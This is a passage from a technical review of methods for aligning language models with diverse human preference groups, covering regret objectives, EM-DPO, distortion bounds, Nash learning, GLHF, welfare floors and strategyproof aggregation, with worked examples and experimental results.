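Like the objective of robust training, this is a game between two players, one choosing the odds over policies and the other the weights on types. An extra row of zeros lets the second player ignore negative regrets. After T rounds, the largest regret under the first player's average odds exceeds the lowest possible value by at most an amount proportional to log(K) · log(T) / T. Once the table exists, the game takes little compute because it needs no further training of the language models.

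When β is close to zero, group A's own policy in the running example is "always a" and group B's is "always b". The table is:

| | Always a | Always b |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of A | 0 | 1 |
| Regret of B | 1 | 0 |

The game selects a coin flip, which leaves both groups with a regret of 0.5.

### Mixing favourites misses the compromise

No other odds would do better. Under each of the two policies the groups' regrets average 0.5, so they average 0.5 under every mixture, and one group must have a regret of at least 0.5. Yet a policy that gives c with probability 10/11 and b with probability 1/11 leaves each group with a regret of only 0.364. The game's solution would be this policy if the table had a third column for "always c", with regrets of 0.3 and 0.4. But the set contains only each group's favourite policy, and "always c" is neither group's favourite.

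The loss can grow with the number of groups. Suppose ten groups each find the other groups' favourites worthless, but all value some compromise at 0.6. The best lottery over the favourites gives each group its favourite a tenth of the time, for a regret of 0.9. The compromise has a regret of 0.4.

A real trained policy keeps some probability on other responses, but this helps little when β is small. At β = 0.1, an even mixture of the two groups' policies produces c about 3% of the time. If we instead multiply the probabilities that the same two policies give each response, take the square root and rescale, the resulting policy produces c 69% of the time, and the larger of the two risks falls to 0.43. Multiplying works better here because it averages the groups' rewards, and c has the highest average. A language model has too many possible responses for exact rescaling, so a developer would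 have to approximate it.

Training a new policy also avoids the limits of a mixture. Chidambaram and colleagues describe a full version that trains the shared policy directly on the largest regret. This takes a lot of computation because every step requires new responses, each scored by all K policies. They therefore tested a lightweight version, which runs weighted DPO on everyone's choices, measures the regrets and then raises the weight of the types with the most regret. Person i's weight is Σ_k w_k γ_ik, where w_k is the weight of type k.

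Whether this version finds the compromise depends on how people choose. If everyone in the running example always picks the response they value more, the groups' rankings are exact opposites, and no weighting puts c first. If their choices instead follow Bradley-Terry with the groups' values as rewards, and the two groups have equal total weight, c beats each of the other responses about 53.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the policy then gives c about two thirds of the time.

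### Results on survey answers

The researchers tested the method with Mistral 7B, an open model, on GlobalOpinionQA, the survey collection that Ramesh and colleagues also used. They simulated 1,500 people from four countries, each with 32 comparisons. They drew each preferred answer at random from the country's real distribution of answers, so less popular views also appeared as preferred answers. The table shows how often a model ranked the two answers correctly. For EM-DPO, the researchers used whichever of the four policies suited each country best.

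| Country (share of people) | One pooled DPO policy | EM-DPO | One policy per country, with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (15%) | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia (20%) | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico (30%) | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan (35%) | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

The smallest group gained the most, but the average over the four countries rose by only half a point. Even policies trained with the true labels were only one point better than the pooled policy, so EM-DPO had little to gain. The experiment also used the evaluation data to choose the best policy for each country, which slightly favours EM-DPO.

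EM-DPO increased the reward margins, the gaps between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, by 29% to 39% over pooled DPO, making them larger even than with true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the method found structure within countries. Since accuracy barely changed, a simpler explanation is that the policies became more confident.

For the shared policy, they measured the regret of each of the four inferred types. Their second dataset, MPI, contains simulated personalities.

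| Regret of | Equal-odds lottery over the four policies | Ordinary DPO | Lightweight regret method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, type 1 | 2.84 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Survey, type 2 | 2.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Survey, type 3 | 3.54 | 3.18 | 1.73 |
| Survey, type 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Survey, largest | 3.54 | 3.18 | 1.73 |
| MPI, type 1 | 5.98 | 0 | 0 |
| MPI, type 2 | 6.26 | 4.14 | 3.44 |
| MPI, type 3 | 4.44 | 0 | 0 |
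| MPI, type 4 | 4.80 | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| MPI, largest | 6.26 | 4.14 | 3.44 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the lightweight method cut the largest regret by 46% on the survey data and by 17% on MPI. The equal-odds lottery did worse than ordinary DPO on both datasets, which fits the argument against mixing favourites. The researchers report no results for a lottery with optimised odds, so the experiment doesn't show how much optimising them would have helped.

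The weights on types probably didn't cause much of the improvement. They start out equal, which gives every person the same weight, as in ordinary DPO. With the published step size of 0.01, a type whose regret stayed 3 points above another's for all 20 rounds would end with less than twice the other's weight. Balancing groups of 80% and 20% would require a weight ratio of four. The lightweight method also trained on about 160,000 comparisons, more than three passes through the survey data, whereas the settings for EM-DPO specify a single pass per round. If ordinary DPO also made a single pass, longer training could explain part of the difference.

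### Why anonymous two-way choices hide the types

EM-DPO had 32 comparisons from each person in the survey experiment. Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice, and Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the types then can't be recovered from choices between two responses, however many people take part. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. If half the population has certain weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent, so the data can't distinguish the two cases.

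We can distinguish these cases from people's choices among three responses. Suppose the only feature is length, with short, medium and long responses coded as −1, 0 and 1. In one population, half the people have a weight of 3 on length and half have −3. In the other, everyone is indifferent to length.

| Question | Divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Short or medium? | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
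| Medium or long? | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Short or long? | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Short, medium or long? | 48% / 5% / 48% | 33% / 33% / 33% |

The medium response is almost nobody's favourite in the divided population, but no comparison of two responses reveals this. More generally, the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 that one choice per person among three or more responses is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people. The theorem requires that the responses vary enough in every feature, that the responses people see don't depend on their type, and that extreme weights are rare enough. It doesn't give the number of people required, which could be very large for a reward model with thousands of features.

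The MPI experiment tested this with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice among phrases such as "act wild and crazy".

| Personality (share of people) | Pooled DPO | EM-DPO, two options | EM-DPO, three options | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (30%) | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Its opposite (30%) | 51.2% | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
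| Third (40%) | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Adding a third option improved accuracy for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy stayed far below the level reached with true labels. The third personality did best under pooled DPO. Picking one of three phrases, rather than one of two, also provides two comparisons instead of one, so some of the gain may come from extra data.

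The paper's subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, overstates the result, because the proof covers only one comparison per person. Two comparisons from each person are enough to distinguish the populations in the example. When people compare medium with short and long with medium, their two answers both favor the longer option or both favor the shorter one 91% of the time in the divided population, but only 50% of the time in the indifferent one. Developers could therefore record who gave each answer instead of offering a third response, though determining one person's weights exactly would require at least as many different comparisons as there are features.

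Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what each kind of data reveals about a single question. An even split between two responses fits a population of people who choose at random, one with two fixed camps, or one in which everyone considers the responses tied but has to pick. Asking some people the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from noise:

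(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person gives two different answers) = τ / 2

Here τ is the variance between people in their average answer, with the two possible answers counted as +1 and −1. If 80% of people always choose a and 20% always choose b, two people disagree 32% of the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so τ is 0.64. If everyone chooses a with probability 80%, two people still disagree 32% of the time, but people also contradict themselves 32% of the time, so τ is zero. τ can therefore distinguish a consistent minority from careless labelling, which pooled comparisons can't do. This requires people to answer afresh the second time, because someone who remembers and repeats a careless answer will look like someone with a firm preference.

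Repeated questions don't reveal ties, so Saravanan and colleagues also let people decline to choose between the two responses. In their simulations, a simple rule for deciding whether to average out disagreement, personalise, or ask further questions was reliable only with both repeated questions and the option to decline.

### Average reward is hidden too

Even a developer who only wants the highest average reward needs to find the types. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about annotators, no algorithm is guaranteed to rank responses by average reward even slightly better than chance. This extends the earlier result of Siththaranjan and colleagues to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry.

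In an example adapted from the paper, 90% of people prefer response 2 by 0.5 points, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer response 1 by 10.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, response 2 wins 56% of comparisons. It would also win 56% if everyone preferred it by 0.24 points. The anonymous data are identical in the two cases, even though response 1 has the higher average reward in the first and response 2 does in the second.

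If a developer can show each comparison to one person of every type, there is an exact solution for Bradley-Terry choices. Write d_u for how much type u prefers response 2. The odds that a unanimous panel favours response 2 are

Π σ(d_u) / Π σ(−d_u) = exp( Σ d_u )

so the unanimous cases alone reveal the sum of the preferences, and therefore the average. The cost is that the method ignores every case with disagreement. With three types whose preferences are 2, 1 and −1.5, the panel would be unanimous only 14% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and always finds the right answer must discard the disagreements too.

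In a test on a chatbot dataset with three simulated preference types, for long, short and medium-length text, training on unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. Separate reward models for each type would use all the data but need more training and memory. A less demanding approximation needs only pairs of comparisons from the same person. It uses them to estimate how much preferences vary and corrects DPO accordingly.

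### A small portfolio for every degree of concern

Even with perfect knowledge of the types, a developer must decide how much priority to give the worst-off. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, build a set of policies for this purpose. They measure welfare by the power mean of the groups' rewards x₁ to x_N:

M_p(x) = ( (1/N) · Σ x_i^p )^(1/p), for p up to 1

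At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest reward as p goes to minus infinity. If two groups have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, the power mean is 0.6 at p = 1, 0.52 at p = 0, and 0.45 at p = −1, and it approaches 0.3 as p goes to minus infinity.

A portfolio is a set of policies that contains, for every p, at least one policy whose power mean is within a chosen factor α of the best possible. With α = 0.9, the loss is never more than 10%. The algorithm starts from p = −ln N / ln(1/α), where the power mean is within that factor of the minimum. It finds the best policy for this p, searches for a higher p up to which that policy remains good enough, and adds a new policy there. It repeats this until it reaches p = 1.

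The number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. For κ = 10 and α = 0.9, this bound is about 22, ignoring a constant factor. The portfolios in the experiments never had more than ten policies. The table gives the largest loss over all values of p.

| Task | 1 policy | 2 policies | 3 policies | Largest portfolio |
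|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a disaster (simulated) | 29% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% (5 policies) |
| Calls from health workers to mothers in India | 8% | 2% | 2% | under 0.1% (7 policies) |
| A taxi serving four routes (simulated) | 34% | 39% | 3% | 1% (10 policies) |

Three policies chosen at random lost 41% to 46%. The taxi results are uneven because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best policy for a given p. None of the tasks involved a language model.

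Each policy in a portfolio is a compromise, since it is the best policy for all the groups together at some p. In the running example, with the two groups weighted equally, "always c" alone is within 6% of the best possible at every p. The best lottery over "always a" and "always b" loses at least 21%, and 23% at p = 1. But a portfolio needn't contain any group's own best policy, so it can't replace a set of benchmarks for measuring regret.

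The percentages depend on the zero point of the rewards. Adding 10 to every value in the example reduces the lottery's loss at p = 1 from 23% to 1.4%, although nobody's situation has changed. Kim and colleagues also take each group's rewards as given, but a developer can't learn them from anonymous choices between two options.

The portfolio is meant to give people policies to choose from, not to serve as a lottery. In the health example, staff could compare how three policies affect each age and education group and then pick one. But all three experiments selected portfolios from policies the researchers had already trained, and measured losses against the best of those. If none of the trained policies is a good compromise, a portfolio can appear nearly optimal without containing one.

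## Comparing each group with its own best policy: Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback

Measuring regret directly requires a benchmark policy for each preference type, and the results are only as good as those benchmarks. Brodkey and colleagues instead prove a limit on how far one policy can fall short of each group's best policy, without training benchmarks or computing the best policy. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), builds on earlier results about the average user.

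### How much value comparisons can hide

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well users fare on average after preference training. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value its policy delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get, on average, only half the value they could have had.

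Every response has a value u between 0 and 1 to each user, and each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · (u(y₁) − u(y₂)) )

Here β measures how reliably people choose, not the strength of the Kullback-Leibler penalty. A user who compares a perfect response with a worthless one picks the perfect one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 4.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

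D(β) = (β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

however many users take part. D is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.07 at β = 4 and 5.0 at β = 10.

Their proof uses a population like this one, with β = 4. For 17% of users, response a has a value of 1 and every other response has a value of 0. For the other 83%, a has a value of 0 and every other response has a value of 0.1. The first group picks a over any alternative 98% of the time and the second does so 40% of the time, so a wins 50% of its comparisons overall. The alternatives also win 50% of the time against one another. The data therefore doesn't distinguish a from the alternatives, even though its average value is 0.17 and theirs is only 0.083, and an algorithm choosing from a long list of responses can only guess.

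The cause is the bend in the logistic curve. At β = 4, a difference in value of 0.1 moves the probability of a choice about 10 percentage points away from 50%. A difference of 1, ten times as large, moves it only 48 points. If the curve were a straight line, average win rates would reveal average values. The bend gets sharper as β rises, so the guarantee is weakest when people choose most reliably. In the limit, comparisons show only which response each person prefers, and D has no upper bound.

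### Nash learning from human feedback

One method achieves this limit exactly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, without giving each response a score of its own. They then look for the policy

max over π, min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

where π′ is any rival policy. Both sides of this contest have the same options, so the solution wins at least half its comparisons against every rival. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium. In voting theory the same rule is known as maximal lotteries.

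Nash learning can produce a policy that chooses among responses at random. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three types of user create a cycle in which the population prefers response 2 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 2. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, a reward model scores one response slightly higher, and a policy trained on that model without a penalty always gives that response. The Nash learning policy gives each response about a third of the time, and a slight change in the mix of users changes these proportions only slightly.

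Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D(β). This holds even if the policy must stay within a fixed Kullback-Leibler distance of the reference policy, as long as the same limit applies to the benchmark.

The guarantee covers only the average user. In the running example, a beats b and c in the pooled comparisons at every β, so Nash learning without a limit on distance always gives a. That policy has the highest possible average value, 0.8, but group B gets nothing from it.

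### Standard preference training and the source of the data

Without a limit on distance from the reference policy, standard preference training has a distortion above D(β) but no higher than D(β)², which is 4.3 at β = 4. Gölz and colleagues found cases where the distortion grows exponentially with β when that distance is limited.

Suppose β is 10 and almost every comparison involves response c. Most users value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. One user in 5,000 values only b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because the few users who value it almost always choose it over c. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although a's average value is about 500 times higher. This does no harm if the policy can give c. But if the reference policy hardly ever gives c, the limit forces a choice between a and b, and the trained policy favors b.

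*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy gives. In a representative setting, the distortion of a version of standard training that clips extreme rewards grows roughly in proportion to β · B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability of being compared and its probability under the reference policy. If people compare responses drawn from the reference policy itself, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning.

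This is reassuring about standard training, but developers don't always meet the condition. For instance, many of the preference pairs for OLMo 3 came from other models. Even sampling from the right model leaves some arbitrariness. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of paraphrases of an answer that happen to be in the sample can change the rewards of the other answers.

### Extending the guarantee to overlapping groups

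Brodkey and colleagues apply the same idea to each group. W_k(π) is the average value that members of group k get from policy π, and W_k* is the value of the best fixed lottery for that group. The group's distortion is W_k* / W_k(π). In the running example, "always a" has a distortion of 1 for group A and an infinite distortion for group B.

If every user belonged to only one group, a developer could run Nash learning separately for each group. But a woman over 45 belongs to at least two groups, and she can receive only one response. A separate policy for every combination of groups would solve this in principle, but 20 groups can produce about a million combinations, most of them with few members or none.

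Those separate policies do show that the goal is achievable. If no fixed lottery beats the policy within any combination, none can beat it on average over a group made up of several combinations. GLHF aims for this property of the group averages without learning each combination separately. For every named group k it guarantees

(chance that the rival wins) − (chance that the rival loses) ≤ ε_k

on average over the group's members, for every fixed lottery that could serve as the rival. The error ε_k shrinks as data accumulate.

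### One specialist per group

GLHF keeps a specialist for each group, consisting of a lottery over the responses and a weight. The overall design comes from *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (2023), which turns an algorithm for learning one policy into one that does well for many overlapping groups. Each user takes part once:

1. The algorithm looks up the user's groups and mixes the lotteries of their specialists. Specialists with larger weights count for more.
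2. It draws one response from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and the user picks one.
3. The winner gets a positive score and the loser a negative one. The more surprising the result, the more the winner gains and the less the loser loses.
4. Each of the user's specialists shifts its lottery towards the winner. Its weight rises if its old lottery would have scored well, and falls otherwise. Specialists for other groups stay the same.

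Suppose the user is a woman over 45. The women's specialist gives response a 40% of the time and b 35%, the over-45 specialist gives a 80% and b 5%, and the two have equal weight. Their mixture then gives a 60% of the time and b 20%. If she picks b over a, b scores 60/80 = +0.75 and a scores −20/80 = −0.25. The women's specialist has an average score of 0.35 × 0.75 − 0.40 × 0.25, or about +0.16, and the over-45 specialist has about −0.16. With a step size of 0.1, their weights change by +1.6% and −1.6%. If she had picked a, which the mixture gives more often, a would have scored only +0.25 and b −0.75.

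The deployed policy is the average of the policies from all rounds. To answer a new user, the system can pick a past round at random and use the policy from that round for the user's combination of groups.

To see why this works, suppose some fixed lottery keeps beating the policy among women. If the women's specialist also beats the policy, the specialist's weight grows and the policy follows it more closely, so the specialist's advantage can't last. If the specialist doesn't beat the policy, the lottery must be beating the specialist too, and that advantage can't last either, because the specialist's own updates move it towards the responses that win.

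### From comparisons to welfare

GLHF sees only who won each comparison, so the guarantee needs a step from winning comparisons to delivering value. Let u be the value a user gets from the policy's response and v the value of a response from the group's best fixed lottery. The shape of the logistic curve gives

2σ( β(u − v) ) − 1 ≤ (β/2) · ( u − v / D(β) )

The left side is the policy's chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Averaged over group k, it is at least −ε_k, because no fixed lottery has a larger advantage than ε_k. The right side averages to (β/2) · ( W_k − W_k* / D(β) ). Rearranging gives

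W_k ≥ W_k* / D(β) − 2ε_k / β

With unlimited data, each group's distortion is therefore at most D(β), the same limit that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, no method can guarantee a lower limit.

At β = 4, this still allows a group to receive slightly less than half of what its best lottery would give it. The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members agree. Let s be the extra average value that members would get if each received a personal favourite instead of the group's best lottery. With unlimited data, the group's loss is at most (D(β) − 1) · s. If the best lottery is worth 0.90 and personal favourites would be worth 0.95, then at β = 4 the loss is at most 0.054, so the distortion is at most 1.06. If all members share a favourite and the policy is free to give it every time, s is zero and the distortion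 approaches 1. A tight limit on distance from the reference policy can make s large even when members agree completely.

This approach avoids two problems with earlier methods. The algorithm never compares reward levels between groups, so adding a constant to one group's values can't change the policy it learns. Each group also has its own guarantee, so a group whose loss can't be reduced doesn't hide another group's shortfall, as it can in robust training. The distortion still depends on the zero point, however, as do the percentage losses in the portfolio experiments.

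### How much data the guarantee needs

When people choose between m responses in the way described above, the error for group k is at most

ε_k = 8√( (m − 1)H / (T·p_k) ) + 8(m − 1)H / (T·p_k)

where T is the number of users, p_k is the group's share of them, and H grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With six groups, H is about 9 in the experiments below, and a hundred times as many groups would only double it. A group's size matters much more. A 1% group needs a training set ten times as large as a 10% group does for the same guarantee.

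In practice the bound is very loose. In the coffee experiment below, the smallest group supplies about 435 comparisons per training run, which gives an ε_k of about 2.5 at 95% confidence, although no margin can exceed 1. Reducing ε_k to 0.1, so that no rival wins more than 55% of the time, would take nearly 200,000 comparisons of the same four coffees from that group alone. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how GLHF performs with a realistic amount of data.

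### The coffee experiment

Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They used data from 375 people to choose the groups and data from the other 3,369 for training and testing. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over (483), women (759), people who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or below (815), people with children (767) and people who work from home (1,424).

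Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, in which the coffee with the higher rating won and a coin flip settled ties. The researchers then measured value using the ratings of people outside the training data. They limited how far a policy could be from uniform probabilities, so no policy could serve one coffee more than about 73% of the time.

In the second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing. The researchers combined these ratings into 1,664 artificial raters. They used 167 of them to choose the groups and the other 1,497 for training and testing. The table gives the largest distortion among the groups, averaged over many training runs.

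| Policy | Coffee | Coffee, choices at β = 4 | Sky | Sky, choices at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

For coffee, the worst-off group received about 93% of its benchmark value under GLHF and 78% under Nash learning. The second row uses the same algorithm without the group labels, so most of the gain comes from the labels.

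With coffee, both methods that ignore groups did worse for the worst-off group than no training. People over 45, women and people with less expertise tended to prefer the coffees that the population liked less. In the data set aside for choosing groups, their average preferences between pairs of coffees correlated negatively with everyone's. The untrained policy serves each coffee a quarter of the time, so these groups still get their favourites fairly often. Training on the whole population moved probability towards the overall favourites, which raised the average value but lowered it for several groups. When the researchers allowed policies to move farther from equal probabilities, Nash learning improved for the population and got worse for these three groups, while GLHF's largest distortion fell from 1.11 to 1.07.

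The running example has the same pattern. Group B gets an average value of 0.53 with equal probabilities, but pooled training at the original penalty strength of 1 reduces it to 0.24. The sky experiment came out differently because two of the six answers were false and few raters liked them best. A policy with equal probabilities gave those two answers a third of the time, so almost any training helped.

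GLHF protected the worst-off coffee group without worsening the average result. Its distortion for the whole population was 0.992, compared with 1.005 for Nash learning. Distortion can fall below 1 because the benchmark is a single lottery for everyone, while GLHF can assign different coffees to different people.

Letting the current policy choose one of the two responses, as in step 2 above, also helped a little. In the sky experiment, GLHF needed 674 comparisons to match the result it reached with twice as many random pairs.

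The gains are probably larger than a developer would see elsewhere. The researchers picked the coffee groups by judgment, partly for their disagreement with the population, and had explored the data before setting any aside. The sky experiment relies on simulated people, whose answers tend to exaggerate differences between groups. The researchers also compared GLHF only with methods that ignore groups. The sky groups produce eight combinations, with about 170 training raters in each, so the researchers could have run Nash learning separately for each combination. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much the specialists add when there are only a few groups.

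### Who can still do badly

A guarantee for every named group protects the average member of each group but may not protect a minority within it. In the earlier example where the developer records only gender, group B is a minority among both women and men. "Always a" is the best fixed lottery for each gender, so it has a distortion of 1 for both, although it fails every member of group B.

Overlap between groups can also make group averages overstate how well people actually fare. In an example like one from Brodkey and colleagues, the users are younger women, older women and older men in equal numbers, and all of them want response a. A policy gives a only to the older women and something worthless to everyone else. Women as a group get half of their best value, and so do older people, because the older women count in both averages. But the population gets only a third. Since everyone agrees,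 GLHF would avoid this outcome with enough data, but a distortion of 2 for every group doesn't rule it out. Adding "everyone" as a group at least gives the population average its own guarantee.

A developer must also name the groups in advance and know each user's memberships in training and when the system answers. This requirement excludes hidden preference groups. The theory also doesn't cover wrong guesses about membership.

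The largest obstacle to using GLHF in a chatbot is that it learns about a single prompt with a short, fixed list of responses. It stores a probability for every response and can't use comparisons on one prompt to learn about another. A language model can receive an unlimited number of prompts and give an enormous number of responses to each. A practical version would have to generalise across prompts and responses, as reward models do, and the present proof doesn't cover that.

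### Absolute welfare floors

GLHF promises each group a share of its own best result, which may be a poor result in absolute terms. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, by Latham and Moharrami, instead sets a floor that a protected group's average reward must reach. The policy that meets the floor at the lowest cost to the target population has the form

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( ( r₁(x, y) + λ·r₂(x, y) ) / η )

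where r₁ is the target population's reward, r₂ the protected group's, and η the strength of the Kullback-Leibler penalty. The algorithm starts with λ = 0 and raises it until the policy reaches the floor. If ordinary training already meets the floor, λ stays at zero and the protected group has no effect on the policy.

Both rewards are estimates, so the policy may fall below the true floor. A cautious version of the algorithm raises the floor by the largest likely error in r₂, so that the policy meets the original floor with a chosen level of confidence. If the algorithm can't find a policy that meets the floor with that confidence, it reports this and returns no policy. Estimation errors are larger for small groups, so the algorithm is most likely to fail for the groups that most need a floor. The proof also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features.

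Latham and Moharrami tested the basic method on about 74,000 training pairs of chatbot responses, with labels for safety and helpfulness standing in for the two groups. They maximised safety and required the policy to close 70% of the gap in helpfulness between the reference policy and the best possible choices. The policy met this target on the test data and raised the safety score. But the scores came from the same fitted reward models used to optimise the policy, and the experiment did not set a floor for any group of people.

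Like the worst-group objective, an absolute floor depends on an arbitrary zero point for the group's rewards. Requiring a minimum improvement over the reference policy, an alternative Latham and Moharrami mention, avoids this problem. In the running example, suppose the reference policy gives each response a third of the time and group B must not end up worse off than under that policy. Ignoring the penalty, the best policy for group A then gives c 89% of the time and a otherwise. Group A's average value rises from 0.57 to 0.73, and group B's stays at 0.53. Applying this kind of requirement to each coffee group would have ruled out policies that left some groups worse off than no training did.

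A floor can work with one shared policy, so the system doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to. But one policy may not be able to meet the floors for several groups at once. In the running example, no shared policy gives both groups more than 0.636, so a floor of 0.7 for each is impossible. GLHF could still give each group its favourite if each user's group were known.

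## Influence in proportion to group size instead of protection of the worst-off

GLHF, welfare floors and the worst-group objective all give each protected group a claim on the policy, however small the group is. A rival view is that a group's influence should be proportional to its size. If a fifth of users want response b, about a fifth of responses should be b.

### What a worst-group objective rewards

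Under the worst-group objective, adding group B to the running example lowers A's value from 1 to 0.636, however small B is. Under a lottery with odds proportional to group size, adding a group making up 1% of the population would lower A's value only to 0.99. Weighting the groups by size in the worst-group objective may not reduce a small group's influence. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a study of whose feedback to collect, gives a case in which such weights stop affecting the result once the welfare measure puts enough priority on the worst-off.

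A group can also gain by splitting. Suppose a school's chatbot can give response a or b. Teachers value a at 1 and b at 0. All parents value b at 1. Half of them (the "mild" parents) value a at 0.8, and the other half (the "firm" parents) value a at 0.

| Groups | Chance of a | Value to teachers | Value to mild parents | Value to firm parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, parents | 62.5% | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
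| Teachers, mild parents, firm parents | 50% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When the firm parents register as a separate group, every parent gains and the teachers lose, although nobody's preferences have changed. Splitting the parents into identical halves would achieve nothing, because the lowest value would stay the same. A defender of the worst-group objective can fairly reply that the split exposed badly-off people whom the parents' average had hidden, but this means the outcome depends on who organises.

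A group can also gain by exaggerating its dislike of a compromise. Suppose group A in the running example reports a value of 0.5 for the compromise c instead of 0.7. The worst-group policy then gives c with probability 10/11 and a with probability 1/11. A's true value rises from 0.636 to 0.727, and B's falls to 0.545. If A reports less than 0.4, the policy replaces c with a coin flip between a and b, and A is worse off than if it had reported honestly.

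*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves with a similar example that people can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF. One of two annotators pretends to dislike a quality that the other values, which raises the outcome's value to the first annotator from 0.5 to 0.75. That figure assumes that the policy must pick a single response. If it can randomise, the annotator still gains, but the value rises only to 0.64.

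### Giving a random user's favourite

The simplest proportional rule, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, picks a user at random and gives that user's favourite response. In the running example, it gives response a 80% of the time and response b 20% of the time. Splitting a group doesn't change the probability of any response, and a user who names a false favourite only makes their real favourite less likely to be chosen.

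This resistance to lying can lower the average value. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, then with k annotators the average value can be as low as 1/k of the best possible. In the earlier example, ten groups agree only on a compromise. Even if that compromise were worth 0.99 to everyone instead of 0.6, random dictatorship with one annotator per group would still give each group an average value of only 0.1.

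Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that limits what people can gain by lying but does not eliminate it. The method estimates how much weight each person puts on each feature of a response, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, provided the policy can vary every feature independently. But when 80% of people want more of a feature and 20% want less, the median falls among the 80%, so the method does little for a minority.

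Rules that depend on group size also let groups cheat by misreporting it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, studied groups that report their preferences and number of members to a provider, which then maximises total value. In tests with Llama-2 7B, one group wanted harmless responses and the other wanted funny ones. A group gained by overstating its size, and also by making its reported preferences more extreme. Charging each group for the loss it causes the others made honest reporting the best strategy in every case tested. A company that trains a shared model for several hospitals could charge such fees, but it's hard to imagine the provider of a public chatbot charging its annotators. The worst-group objective at least gives nobody a reason to inflate a group's size with fake accounts.

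### Bounding each group's share from comparisons

Recruiting a representative set of raters doesn't produce proportional responses. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) weights raters to form a demographically representative panel and reports better results than training on the full pool. But in the running example, a perfectly representative panel is still 80% group A, and ordinary training on its comparisons gives mostly response a.

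Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, make the policy's output proportional instead. (They are a different team from the one behind the policy portfolios.) Their method uses only pooled comparisons, and it treats everyone with the same favourite response as a group. They set out four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if some people move a response up their rankings, its probability doesn't fall.
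- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone ranks one response above another, the policy gives the first at least as much probability.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** the probability of each response is at least α times the share of people who rank it first. At α = 1 the match is exact.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** whatever a group reports, the probability of its favourite stays below a limit that depends on the group's true size. The limit reaches 1 only if the group includes everyone.

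Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, standard preference training and Nash learning violate the last two axioms. If 51% of people prefer a to b, both methods always give a. Random dictatorship satisfies all four axioms, but it requires knowing everyone's favourite response, and pooled comparisons don't show how many people favour each one.

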